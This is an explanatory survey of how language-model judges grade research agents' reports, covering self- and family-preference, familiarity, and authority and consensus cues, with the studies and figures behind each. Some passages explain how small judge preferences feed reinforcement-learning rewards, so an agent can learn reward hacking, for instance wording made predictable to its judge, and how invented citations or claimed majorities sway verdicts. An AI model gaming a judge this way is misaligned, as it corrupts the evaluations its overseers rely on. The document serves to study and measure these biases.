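# Biases of language-model judges when grading contested research claims

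## What does a model judge do, and what makes a research claim hard for it to grade?

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference answer, miss most of what makes a long answer good. Much of what judges now grade comes from research agents, which are language models that search, read or experiment over many steps and then write a report. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes their work as a loop of planning, gathering evidence, analysing it and reporting.

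Some of those reports deal with contested claims, which informed experts disagree about and no available test can settle. Claims about how hard it will be to align AI (to make AI systems reliably act as their developers intend) are an example. A judge has no answer key for these claims but still grades them, so the grade has to come from something in the text or in the judge.

### From a grade to a ranking or a reward

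In the simplest common set-up, which Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) call pointwise evaluation in *LLMs-as-Judges*, the judge reads one text and returns a score. In pairwise evaluation, also common, it reads two answers to the same question and names the better one. These judgments can be inconsistent. Li and colleagues point out that a judge can give one text a 5 and another a 4 and still pick the second when comparing them side by side. It can also place A above B and B above C without placing A above C.

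The remaining set-up gives the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, and asks about each item separately. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a benchmark for research agents, attach a weight w between −5 and 5 to each criterion. The judge returns a mark m of 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it does not. The score is then

score = (sum of w × m over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

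A rubric might have three items: "describes the main experiments" (+5), "explains their limits" (+3) and "misstates a cited result" (−4). A report that earns full credit for the first item, half credit for the second and no penalty for the third scores (5 + 1.5)/8, or 0.81. If the judge decides that the report misstated a result, the score falls to 0.31.

Turning a judge's grades into a ranking is mostly simple arithmetic, because whoever runs the benchmark can average the scores or count the wins. *CompareDR* (2026) evaluates nine research systems with both single ratings and pairwise comparisons. The nine systems make 36 pairs, and the judge reads each pair in both orders under each of 323 guidelines, for a total of 23,256 comparisons.

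Training puts more weight on the grade. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company trained its deep research agent on tasks that ran from questions with known answers to open-ended ones with rubrics, and used a reasoning model as the grader. The method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earned a high number, the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) spells out one such reward:

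R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

The agent writes a group of reports on the same question. The training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each report's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and pushes the agent towards the reports that come out above zero. If the judge is equally lenient to every report, the leniency has no effect, because it raises the mean by the same amount. But a small preference between reports can have as much effect as a large one. For example, rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 produce the same push as rewards of 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.30. So when several reports on a disputed question are about equally good, a habit of the judge that shifts rewards by 0.02 can determine which of them the agent learns to imitate. This makes reward hacking possible, which means raising the reward without doing the task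 better.

### Agreement with human graders

Researchers usually check a judge by having people grade a sample of the same texts and seeing how often the judge agrees with them. Sharma and colleagues did this with 2,593 criteria that people wrote for 101 research questions. Nine annotators and three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) applied the criteria to 303 reports from three commercial agents. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1. For each possible verdict, this score combines how often the humans agreed when the judge gave that verdict with how often the judge agreed when the humans gave it, and then averages the results across verdicts. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

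The judges' agreement scores were 0.72 to 0.76 when they could choose only "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also choose "partially satisfied". The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) also describes lower agreement on partly satisfied items, both among strong models and between those models and human experts. Rubric wording affects agreement too. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the criteria at greater length, two-verdict agreement on one agent's reports fell from 0.760 to 0.564.

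Those figures are respectable for what the items check, which is whether a report covers what the user requested and what an informed reader would expect, connects its sources, uses fitting references, reads clearly and follows instructions. The item writers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and kept to topics they knew, but they were not specialists in each subject. An item can penalise a factual error that its writer foresaw, but it cannot record which side of an open dispute is right unless the writer took a side. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a research agent trained on rubric scores, says that concrete, well-defined items make judges less prone to bias. That is plausible for an item such as "names the main experiments" but much less so for "weighs the evidence fairly", and grading a contested claim depends mostly on items of the second kind.

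Human graders of research reports often disagree with each other, which makes it harder to measure a judge against them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), paid experts ranked reports on 200 computer science questions, with two experts for each comparison. The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge's verdict matched the experts' on 51.6%. Ties explain part of the low agreement between experts, which rises to 82.9% with half credit for cases where only one expert called a tie. On the pairs where the experts agreed, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time.

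Other studies find that judges agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports 68% agreement between judge and experts on AI-written research reports, against 58% among the experts, though on only ten pairs. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), where the task was to say whether an answer stated a given claim, the judge Claude Sonnet 5 reached a kappa of 0.59 with the experts, who reached 0.48 among themselves. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. These results don't show that the judge is better than the experts, because a judge that tracks the panel's common tendency will match each member fairly well, while two members with different quirks will match each other less often.

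*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) comes closest of these studies to testing contested claims. In this astronomy pilot, human and model raters labelled, among other things, whether scientific questions had been answered. The two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, agreed at a kappa of 0.17, barely above chance. The models agreed with one another more than with either human rater. The study attributes much of the disagreement to its own labels, which defined "substantially resolved" too loosely. Still, the pattern is a reason not to count agreeing model judges as independent opinions.

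Agreement with human experts is a poor test of a judge when the experts disagree with each other. If they split evenly over which of two reports is better, the judge agrees with half of them whichever report it picks. A judge that always picks the more confident report therefore gets the same 50% agreement score as one that picks at random, and nobody can distinguish the two by their scores.

Model judges look more accurate when they are compared with the average of several experts' ratings. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compares its scores for 72 reports with the mean rating of three experts and finds rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83. The mean is good evidence of which reports a panel likes overall, but it hides the panel's disagreements. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that losing such information can lead evaluators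 to choose a worse judge. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must usually pick one, and evaluators then merge the picks into a single "gold" label. In an experiment with five commercial models rating the toxicity of text, the judge selected by standard checks performed 34% worse than the judge selected by checks that allowed for such double answers. Rating toxicity is very different from grading research reports, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

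The same merging happens in training data. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked at least three experts to compare each pair of reports and used the majority's choice as the label. A two-to-one split therefore produces the same training label as a unanimous verdict.

### The counterfactual test for bias

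There is a way to examine a judge that needs no answer key and no human consensus. Change one feature of a text, keep the content, and see whether the grade moves. Bias, in this sense, is a systematic shift in the grade caused by something other than the quality of the work. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives the formal version. Let s(x) be the judge's score for an input x, and let T be a transformation that preserves the facts and the logical structure of the answer. An unbiased judge satisfies

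E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E is the average. Averages are necessary because a judge may give the same text different scores on different runs, so a single changed grade proves little. The altered text is a content-preserving rewrite: new wording, same claims and same evidence.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses a second design. It starts with pairs in which one answer is known to be better, removes a superficial feature from the better answer, adds it to the worse one, and checks whether the verdict flips. To test for consensus bias, it leaves both answers unchanged and adds a signal that most people favour the worse one. This test is more demanding because a biased judge makes a clear mistake instead of just shifting a score. But it requires a known better answer, which contested claims lack, so only the first design can be applied to them without adjustment.

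*Inside the Unfair Judge* counts confidence among the surface features that should not affect a grade. That is reasonable when the answer is a sum or a date. But on an open question, "these methods will fail" and "these methods may fail" are different claims, and a grader is right to mark down the first if it goes beyond the evidence.

The best-known biases concern position and length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that the preference for whichever answer comes first has almost disappeared in 2026 judges. However, in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which used twelve judges, including some small ones, only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. All five of the 2026 language-model judges that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested still favour longer text, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the size and even the direction of this bias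 depend on the model family.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and three things to grade

Some claims give a judge much less basis for a grade than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy. People readily recognise a bus in a picture, for example, though nobody can write down exactly what makes the picture show one. The problem is with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is itself systematically flawed, as it was when nineteenth-century physicists accepted a luminiferous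 aether for which they had no evidence.

They argue that alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks. A team that wants a more capable model can train one and run a benchmark, but it cannot test whether a very capable model is safe by releasing it where it could do serious harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, suggests that this lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests or models deliberately trained to misbehave, and must then judge what the results imply for a different and stronger system. They must also judge what the results show in combination. Ten papers that share one doubtful assumption are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and the shared assumption is easy to miss.

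This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and plenty of alignment work is well defined. For example, a grader can check whether an experiment's code runs. A grader might assess three separate things.

Of the questions a judge grades, whether the sources support the text comes closest to having a clear-cut answer, but it still leaves room for disagreement. When Hwang and colleagues had experts and a judge examine the same claims, the two agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim's citations fully supported it and 75% of the time on whether they were relevant to it. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts.

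Judging whether an argument is sound requires a reader who knows where it might go wrong. In alignment research, the weakest step is often the inference from a result on today's models to a forecast about later ones. That inference can be unsound even when every citation in the report is accurate.

No grader can currently check whether a report's conclusion about a contested claim is true. A rubric item for "accuracy" leaves unclear whether it means faithful citation, sound reasoning or a true conclusion. This hardly matters on a settled question, where the three tend to go together, but on an open one a report can cite faithfully, reason badly and still be right.

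### One question, several reports

Suppose a developer asks research agents whether current alignment methods, mainly training on human or model feedback, will work for much more capable systems. Informed people give opposite answers. The base report describes a few experiments, explains their limits and concludes that current methods may not work for such systems. Four other reports use the same evidence.

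| Report | What differs from the base report |
|---|---|
| Wording | "May not carry over" becomes "will clearly not carry over" |
| Citations | The same findings appear under the name of a famous laboratory, or as what most experts believe |
| Conclusion | The report concludes that current methods will probably carry over |
| Author | A model from the judge's own family wrote the report |

The citations report is the closest to a clean counterfactual test, provided that the famous name adds no information. The wording report is a less clean test because its claim is stronger than the base report's and may deserve a lower grade. The conclusion report changes the content, but if experts draw both conclusions from much the same experiments, a judge that consistently grades one above the other should do so because of a difference in the argument. Two models never produce the same text, so for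 the author report an experimenter must either keep the text and change only the name on it, or have the other model write the report and try to account for every resulting difference in quality.

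## Do judges favour text from their own model family?

A judge shows self-preference when it grades its own output higher than the quality warrants, and family preference when it does the same for output from other models in its model line or from its developer. Both are hard to measure because the text a judge prefers may in fact be better. A model that writes excellent reports should often rank its own reports first when it acts as a judge.

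Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the problem as an equation. When a judge compares its own answer with a rival's, the probability that it picks its own is

P = σ(δ + b)

where δ is how much better its own answer really is, b is its bias towards that answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A high win rate can come from either term. In one of their tests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the Llama judge split the same pairs evenly. That looks like self-preference on the Qwen judge's part. But a panel of three unrelated models preferred the Qwen answers 54.5% of the time, so by the panel's standard the Qwen judge slightly underrated its own work. Any measurement of this bias needs some stand-in for quality, and it is only as good as the stand-in.

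### Changing the judge and keeping the answer

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used other judges as the stand-in. They tested four families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families. The 194 prompts, six pairs, two presentation orders and four judges produced 9,312 judgments. No judge read its own output, so the study measures only family preference.

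Each comparison has one point to share between two answers. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders gives it the whole point, and a judge that switches gives each answer half. On average, Qwen's judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 of a point, only 0.076 more than the 0.544 they received from the other three judges, which had no family tie to Qwen. Qwen's judge gave answers from the other families 0.460, but the 0.160 gap between its two averages overstates its bias because Qwen's answers were also the strongest in the panel.

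For Yi, the obvious measure understates the bias instead of overstating it. Yi's judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and the other families' answers 0.501. The other judges gave Yi answers only 0.421, so Yi's judge added 0.076, the same as Qwen's. This bias was hidden because Yi's answers were weaker.

The first method compares one judge's ratings of different families' answers, and the second compares different judges' ratings of the same family's answers.

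| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for it | Row-wise gap | Column-wise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |

(Llama's last figure differs by 0.001 from the subtraction because of rounding.) A little algebra shows why the second method works. Write the support that judge j gives to family c as

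P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

where b(c) is the general strength of family c's answers and g(j, c) is whatever judge j in particular adds or takes away. The b terms sum to zero across families, and the g terms sum to zero along every row and column. For family f and its own judge, the two gaps then come to

row-wise gap = 4/3 × (b + g)

column-wise gap = 4/3 × g

The second line does not include the strength of a family's answers, which added 0.084 to the row-wise gap for Qwen and subtracted 0.080 from it for Yi. Across the four families, the row-wise gap correlates at 0.95 with answer strength, so it mostly measures quality.

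Averaged over families, the lift for text from a judge's own family is 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues reran the analysis in 72 versions and found a positive lift every time, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and dropping Qwen as a judge cut the main estimate to 3.7. Unstable verdicts also lower the estimate, because the judges reversed their pick in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and those pairs count as ties. Among pairs with stable verdicts the lift is 21.1 points, but this isn't a better estimate because that subset over-represents the steadier judges.

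The column-wise method also has a weakness, because it treats the other judges as the standard. Qwen's judge might detect real merit in Qwen answers that the others miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those had verdicts from all four judges. On this subset, the same-family coefficient, which measures the favour on a log-odds scale, rose from 0.370 to 0.382 when the researchers added the human verdict to the regression. It should have shrunk if the favour had been a response to quality that people could see. The annotators' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.48), so subtler differences in quality could still explain some of the favour.

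### Some judges show no favour

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, put human ratings at the centre of the method. Nine models answered 596 prompts, mostly general questions and summarisation tasks, and three trained raters scored every answer on criteria such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then scored all the answers. Leaving out an adjustment for each criterion, the regression is

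judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a sibling model wrote it)

β allows for judges that follow the human ratings closely or loosely. γ is self-preference and λ is family preference, both in points of score at equal human-rated quality.

γ was positive for the two GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and near zero for two older Claude models. It was negative for Llama 3 8B, which marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to the source text. Family preference appeared in the GPT and Claude families but not in Llama or Mistral. Llama also had the smallest lift in Awuni and colleagues' panel, so the two studies' results for that family are roughly consistent despite their different methods.

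The effects in *Play Favorites* are small in absolute terms, but nearly all average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. The self-preference was about as large as the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it can change which of two good systems ranks first. The estimates also depend on how well the human scores measure quality. If raters miss a real difference, or judges favour long answers more than raters do, the regression can wrongly attribute the discrepancy to self-preference.

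Some researchers have looked for the bias and not found it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares three families on identical questions. After subtracting the human scores and the average effect of unrelated judges, it finds remaining differences between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, all within the range of chance. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses frontier models as judges, reports no strong pattern of judges passing their own family's answers more often. Judging whether an answer is safe for a child probably depends less on taste than judging which essay is better, which may explain part of the difference. However, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, collected 1.3 million scores for image captions and found self-preference in all twelve models they tested. Models in some families also favoured each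 other. Their method, like the column-wise one, compares judges with each other and has no human standard.

Judges' preference for text from their own model family therefore varies a good deal by judge and by task. Neither the developer's name nor an average over models can show whether a particular judge has this preference, so finding out requires testing that judge.

### Hidden names and false labels

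Most of the judges so far are models from 2023 to 2025. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested much newer ones on specialist questions, which come closer to research reports than everyday chat does. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical search tool. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The main measure again keeps the answer fixed:

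rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own judge

A positive value means that the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight judges had a positive value, with an average of 1.22 places on a list of eight and a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Medical specialty made little difference by comparison, and without the grading rubric the bias was 1.26. In simulated consultations with patients, it fell to between 0.53 and 0.62.

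Counting wins would have missed some of this self-preference. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers above a rival's only 30% and 19% of the time, because those answers were the weakest in the set, but they still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Raw scores can also mislead, because a harsh judge can give its own answers low scores and other answers even lower ones. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

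For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the ranking with the author's name on every answer. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so the obvious safeguard, anonymising the answers, did not reduce the bias. Something in the text itself must be enough to produce it.

The evidence on families is less direct. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that figure combines each model's ranking of its own answer with its ranking of the other model's. Ansari and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. If judges had not favoured the other model in their family, including those rankings should have roughly halved the figure, so its size suggests that they did favour it. The study's larger limitation is that physicians had not finished their blinded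 review of the answers, so quality was measured against the other judges' rankings. A judge that correctly ranked its own answer higher than the others did would therefore count as biased.

A label can also shift a grade by itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a shared pool of 200 fixed sentences. The models then judged one another's selections and their own. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher raw scores, but this preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The researchers then added labels, some true and some false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point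 scale when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model".

The researchers repeated the labelling with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had first rewritten in one style. This test changed only the named author and kept the text the same, and its material is fairly close to a research report. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by slightly more, but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1. The proposal's real author made no difference. However, this is weak evidence about hidden favouritism, because the researchers had paired proposals that the judge already scored about equally without labels.

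The two studies seem to disagree about labels, since naming the author slightly reduced the bias in the medical test. One possible reason is that Ansari and colleagues showed model names, which a model does not necessarily connect with itself, whereas the words "your own" are unambiguous. Nobody has tested that explanation. The medical result is more relevant when judges grade reports without author labels, as they usually do in benchmarks.

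### The familiarity explanation

A judge may not need to know who wrote a text to favour its own model family. The leading explanation, the familiarity account, is that judges give higher grades to text they find predictable. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), and the average over a text measures how predictable the text is to that model. Researchers often report the inverse, perplexity, which is low for predictable text. A model's own output is highly predictable to it, and so is the output of sibling models trained on similar data. If the familiarity account is right, judges should also prefer model-written to human-written prose, in both papers and critiques.

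Whether judges favour text for its authorship or for its predictable wording matters for training. The reward method described earlier compares an agent's reports only with other reports by the same agent, so a bonus for authorship would apply equally to all of them and cancel out. A bonus for predictable wording would vary between reports, so the agent would learn to use wording that is more predictable to its judge.

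Awuni and colleagues measured predictability directly. Their judges assigned same-family text an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for text from other families, which means a typical token had a probability of about 0.50 in same-family text and 0.25 in other text. When the researchers added this difference to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The same-family effect on an answer's odds fell from a factor of about 1.35 to about 1.12, so predictability did not account for all of the favour.

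The 61% does not establish how much of the family preference is caused by familiarity. The researchers observed that predictable text and high grades go together, but they did not vary a text's predictability to test its effect on the grade. A third factor could produce both. A model family trained to write clear, well-organised answers would find such answers predictable and might also be right to grade them highly. In addition, adding a variable to a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even when it explains none of the effect in question, so the change in a coefficient between two such models does not measure the share explained by the added variable. The measurement also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

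The missing experiment would give a judge two texts of equal quality that differ in predictability and see which it prefers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to build such pairs from short stories by one small model but could not. Telling the model to write something improbable did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the randomness of its word choice did, but it also made some of them incoherent. In one, the river on a map has been gone for centuries and, a paragraph later, has been erased. The two researchers read eight pairs blind and preferred the more predictable story in six. They did not run a judge on the pairs, because a judge with the same preference might simply be choosing the better story.

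Their main experiment offers little support for the account. They tested two families of small open models at successive stages of training, both as writers and as judges. Training made the stories up to 25% less surprising to an outside model. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, no trained version's preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point on the best estimate, though the data could not rule out a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. The experiment therefore shows that training did little to create a general preference for predictable prose. It cannot show whether a judge favours prose that is predictable because it resembles the judge's own, since every judge read the other family's stories.

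*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studies judges comparing answers in different languages, also finds that predictability explains only part of a verdict. The correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, and judges still preferred English to Chinese answers when the perplexity difference was the same. Chae and colleagues go further and treat their own result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model's selections had a recognisable pattern but judges did not favour them without a label.

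Their objection is weaker than it looks because every selection used the same sentences in shuffled order, so little of the text would be predictable to a judge.

*Beyond the Surface* comes closest to an intervention. Chen, Wang and colleagues had a separate model rewrite both competitors' answers in one style while keeping their content, then measured self-preference again. They defined self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. It fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Style therefore accounts for much of the self-preference, at least in these models. It is still unclear whether predictability is the part of style that matters.

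### Is the preference deserved?

Judges may prefer their own answers because those answers are right. Researchers can check this on tasks with an answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

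For strong models the objection mostly holds. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct about 97% of the time, partly because the model was seldom wrong. When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the factual questions. In such cases, stronger models tended to choose their own answer more often than weaker ones did.

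Even those numbers do not establish favouritism. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two possibilities by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model:

excess = (judge's vote for its own wrong answer) − (judge's vote for another model's wrong answer)

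On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62% and other models' wrong answers about 43%, an excess of 19 points. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% and had almost no excess. Over 37,448 comparisons, subtracting the vote for other models' wrong answers left only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Most of what those methods had measured was ordinary error on hard questions.

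The subtraction removed about 99% of the measured bias in mathematics, but only 79% in following general instructions and 68% in truthfulness, which are open-ended tasks. Other language models had decided which answer was worse on those two tasks, so the answer key may contain errors. Together, the two studies show that much apparent self-preference arises because the judge's own answer is better or because the judge is confused, but that some judges also have a real bias.

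### When there is no answer key

Both tests depend on knowing which answers are wrong, so nobody can run them on a report's conclusion about a contested claim. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect the patterns they found to carry over to subjective tasks, because the likely causes lie in how models are built and trained. That is a reasonable inference, but none of the studies above measured family preference on disputed research questions.

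Some parts of such a report, including its citations, can be checked as right or wrong. A researcher could test whether a judge overlooks false citations more often when a model from its own family wrote the report. The result would be evidence of how carefully the judge checks citations, but it wouldn't show whether the judge prefers some conclusions to others.

The quality of a report's conclusions has to be estimated from human ratings or other judges' scores, and neither reliably separates bias from a defensible preference. Suppose experts split evenly between two reports, and a judge prefers the one from its own family 70% of the time. A regression like the one in *Play Favorites* would count the excess over the experts' average as bias, although half the experts share the judge's preference. The judge might be favouring familiar prose, or it might find that report's argument better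 for reasons those experts would accept.

Other judges are no better as a standard. If one developer's models tend to reach the same conclusion about alignment, their judge may favour a report from its own family for that conclusion, and the column-wise gap would look the same as if it had favoured the style. The gap will be zero if every developer's models tend to reach that conclusion, because all the judges will favour it.

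## Do judges defer to authority and majority opinion?

Readers who cannot tell whether a conclusion is true often look at who else accepts it, and model judges may do the same. Researchers have tested judges with four kinds of cues: a citation added to a text, the name of an author or institution, a general label such as "expert", and a statement that most people or most experts agree. Authority bias is the tendency to grade a text higher because it cites a prestigious source or carries a prestigious name, regardless of what the source adds to the text. Consensus framing is wording that presents a claim as the majority or expert view.

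It matters whether a cue about authority or majority opinion comes from inside or outside the report. A research agent writes the report's citations and its sentences about what experts think, but it doesn't control an author label or an earlier reviewer's note that the judge also sees. Many of the experiments use outside cues because researchers can change them without changing the text.

### The CALM tests of 2024

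*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM, a collection of tests for twelve biases, which later researchers still use. To test for deference to authority and majority opinion, the researchers took questions with two answers each, one of which the source dataset marked as better. In the authority test, a language model invented a book, web address or quotation as a source for the worse answer. In the majority test, the researchers told the judge that a large share of people preferred the worse answer.

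The judge then compared the answers again, and the researchers counted how often its verdict stayed the same. As a baseline, they repeated the comparisons without changing anything.

| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict with an invented citation | Same verdict with a claimed majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 63.8% |
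| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 71.0% |

An invented citation changed 1 to 24 more verdicts per 100 than the plain repeat did, and a claimed majority changed 13 to 31 more. Claude 3.5 resisted most of the twelve biases better than the other judges, but it was the judge most easily swayed by a claimed majority.

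All six judges are long out of date, so these figures are only of historical interest. The authority test also could not detect a bias against citations, because it always added the citation to the worse answer. A judge that distrusted citations would have stayed with the better answer and appeared robust.

### Invented and real citations

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reran the CALM tests in October 2026 and put invented citations on the better answer as well as the worse one, which reveals whether judges penalize citations. It tested ordinary language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing a verdict. The typed decision models marked down answers with citations. The typical one picked the better answer 66% of the time with no citations, 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation and 41%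 when the better answer had it. The ordinary judges of 2026 were also biased against better answers with invented citations, and citations affected them at least as much as they affected the 2024 judges.

This distrust is hard to call a fault, because the citations were fake and some were implausible. A grader who spots a made-up reference should lower the mark. The paper leaves open whether the distrust is a fault, since only a test with real citations could settle that.

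Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied real citations using 12,249 pairs of cited answers to scientific questions. Researchers had already compared the answers in each pair, and four open-weight judges then compared the same pairs. The human raters could open the sources, but the judges could not. Both groups preferred answers that drew on a wider spread of sources, the judges more strongly. Each one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's spread relative to its rival's was associated with a chance of winning that was 1.8 percentage points higher among the humans and 5.2 to 7.5 points higher among the judges. The humans slightly preferred answers with fewer citations overall. Two judges shared that preference, one of them strongly, and the other two showed no clear pattern.

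Those results are correlations. Answers with varied sources may be better in ways that the controls for length and distinct content did not capture. A smaller experiment on 169 pairs changed the reference lists directly. Wrong past years, future years and scrambled titles each lowered the judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points, while attaching web addresses to the wrong titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. Wrong past years lowered every judge's preference more than future years did. A judge checking whether the sources could exist should have penalized future years most, so these judges were probably responding to something else about the lists.

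None of this evidence isolates the effect of a source's prestige. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* comes closer, although it tests how models respond to claims, not how they grade them. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) varied whether a claim was true, whether its citation was real and how prestigious the cited venue was. Across seven models, adding a citation, real or fake, raised the rate of made-up content, and the venue's prestige made almost no difference. If grading works the same way, an agent would gain little by citing famous venues rather than obscure ones, but that is a guess.

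### Names of authors and institutions

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from studies of hiring, in which employers receive the same CV under different names. They took ten papers from the journal *PNAS* and replaced the real authors with invented ones at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. GPT-4o-mini then acted as journal editor and as specialist reviewer. They collected 402,500 responses in the winter of 2024–25.

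Affiliation with a little-known university lowered a paper's quality score by about 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing.

The effect on decisions was much less robust. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of papers from little-known universities, against a baseline of 6.7%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). The editor's rejections hardly changed, and no single field showed a clear effect of prestige on rejection. One finding about rejection did remain significant after correction: women fared worse relative to men at little-known universities than at famous ones.

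The audit used one small model, now old, and ten papers that had already passed peer review. Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on weaker papers, where a small change in score could change the decision.

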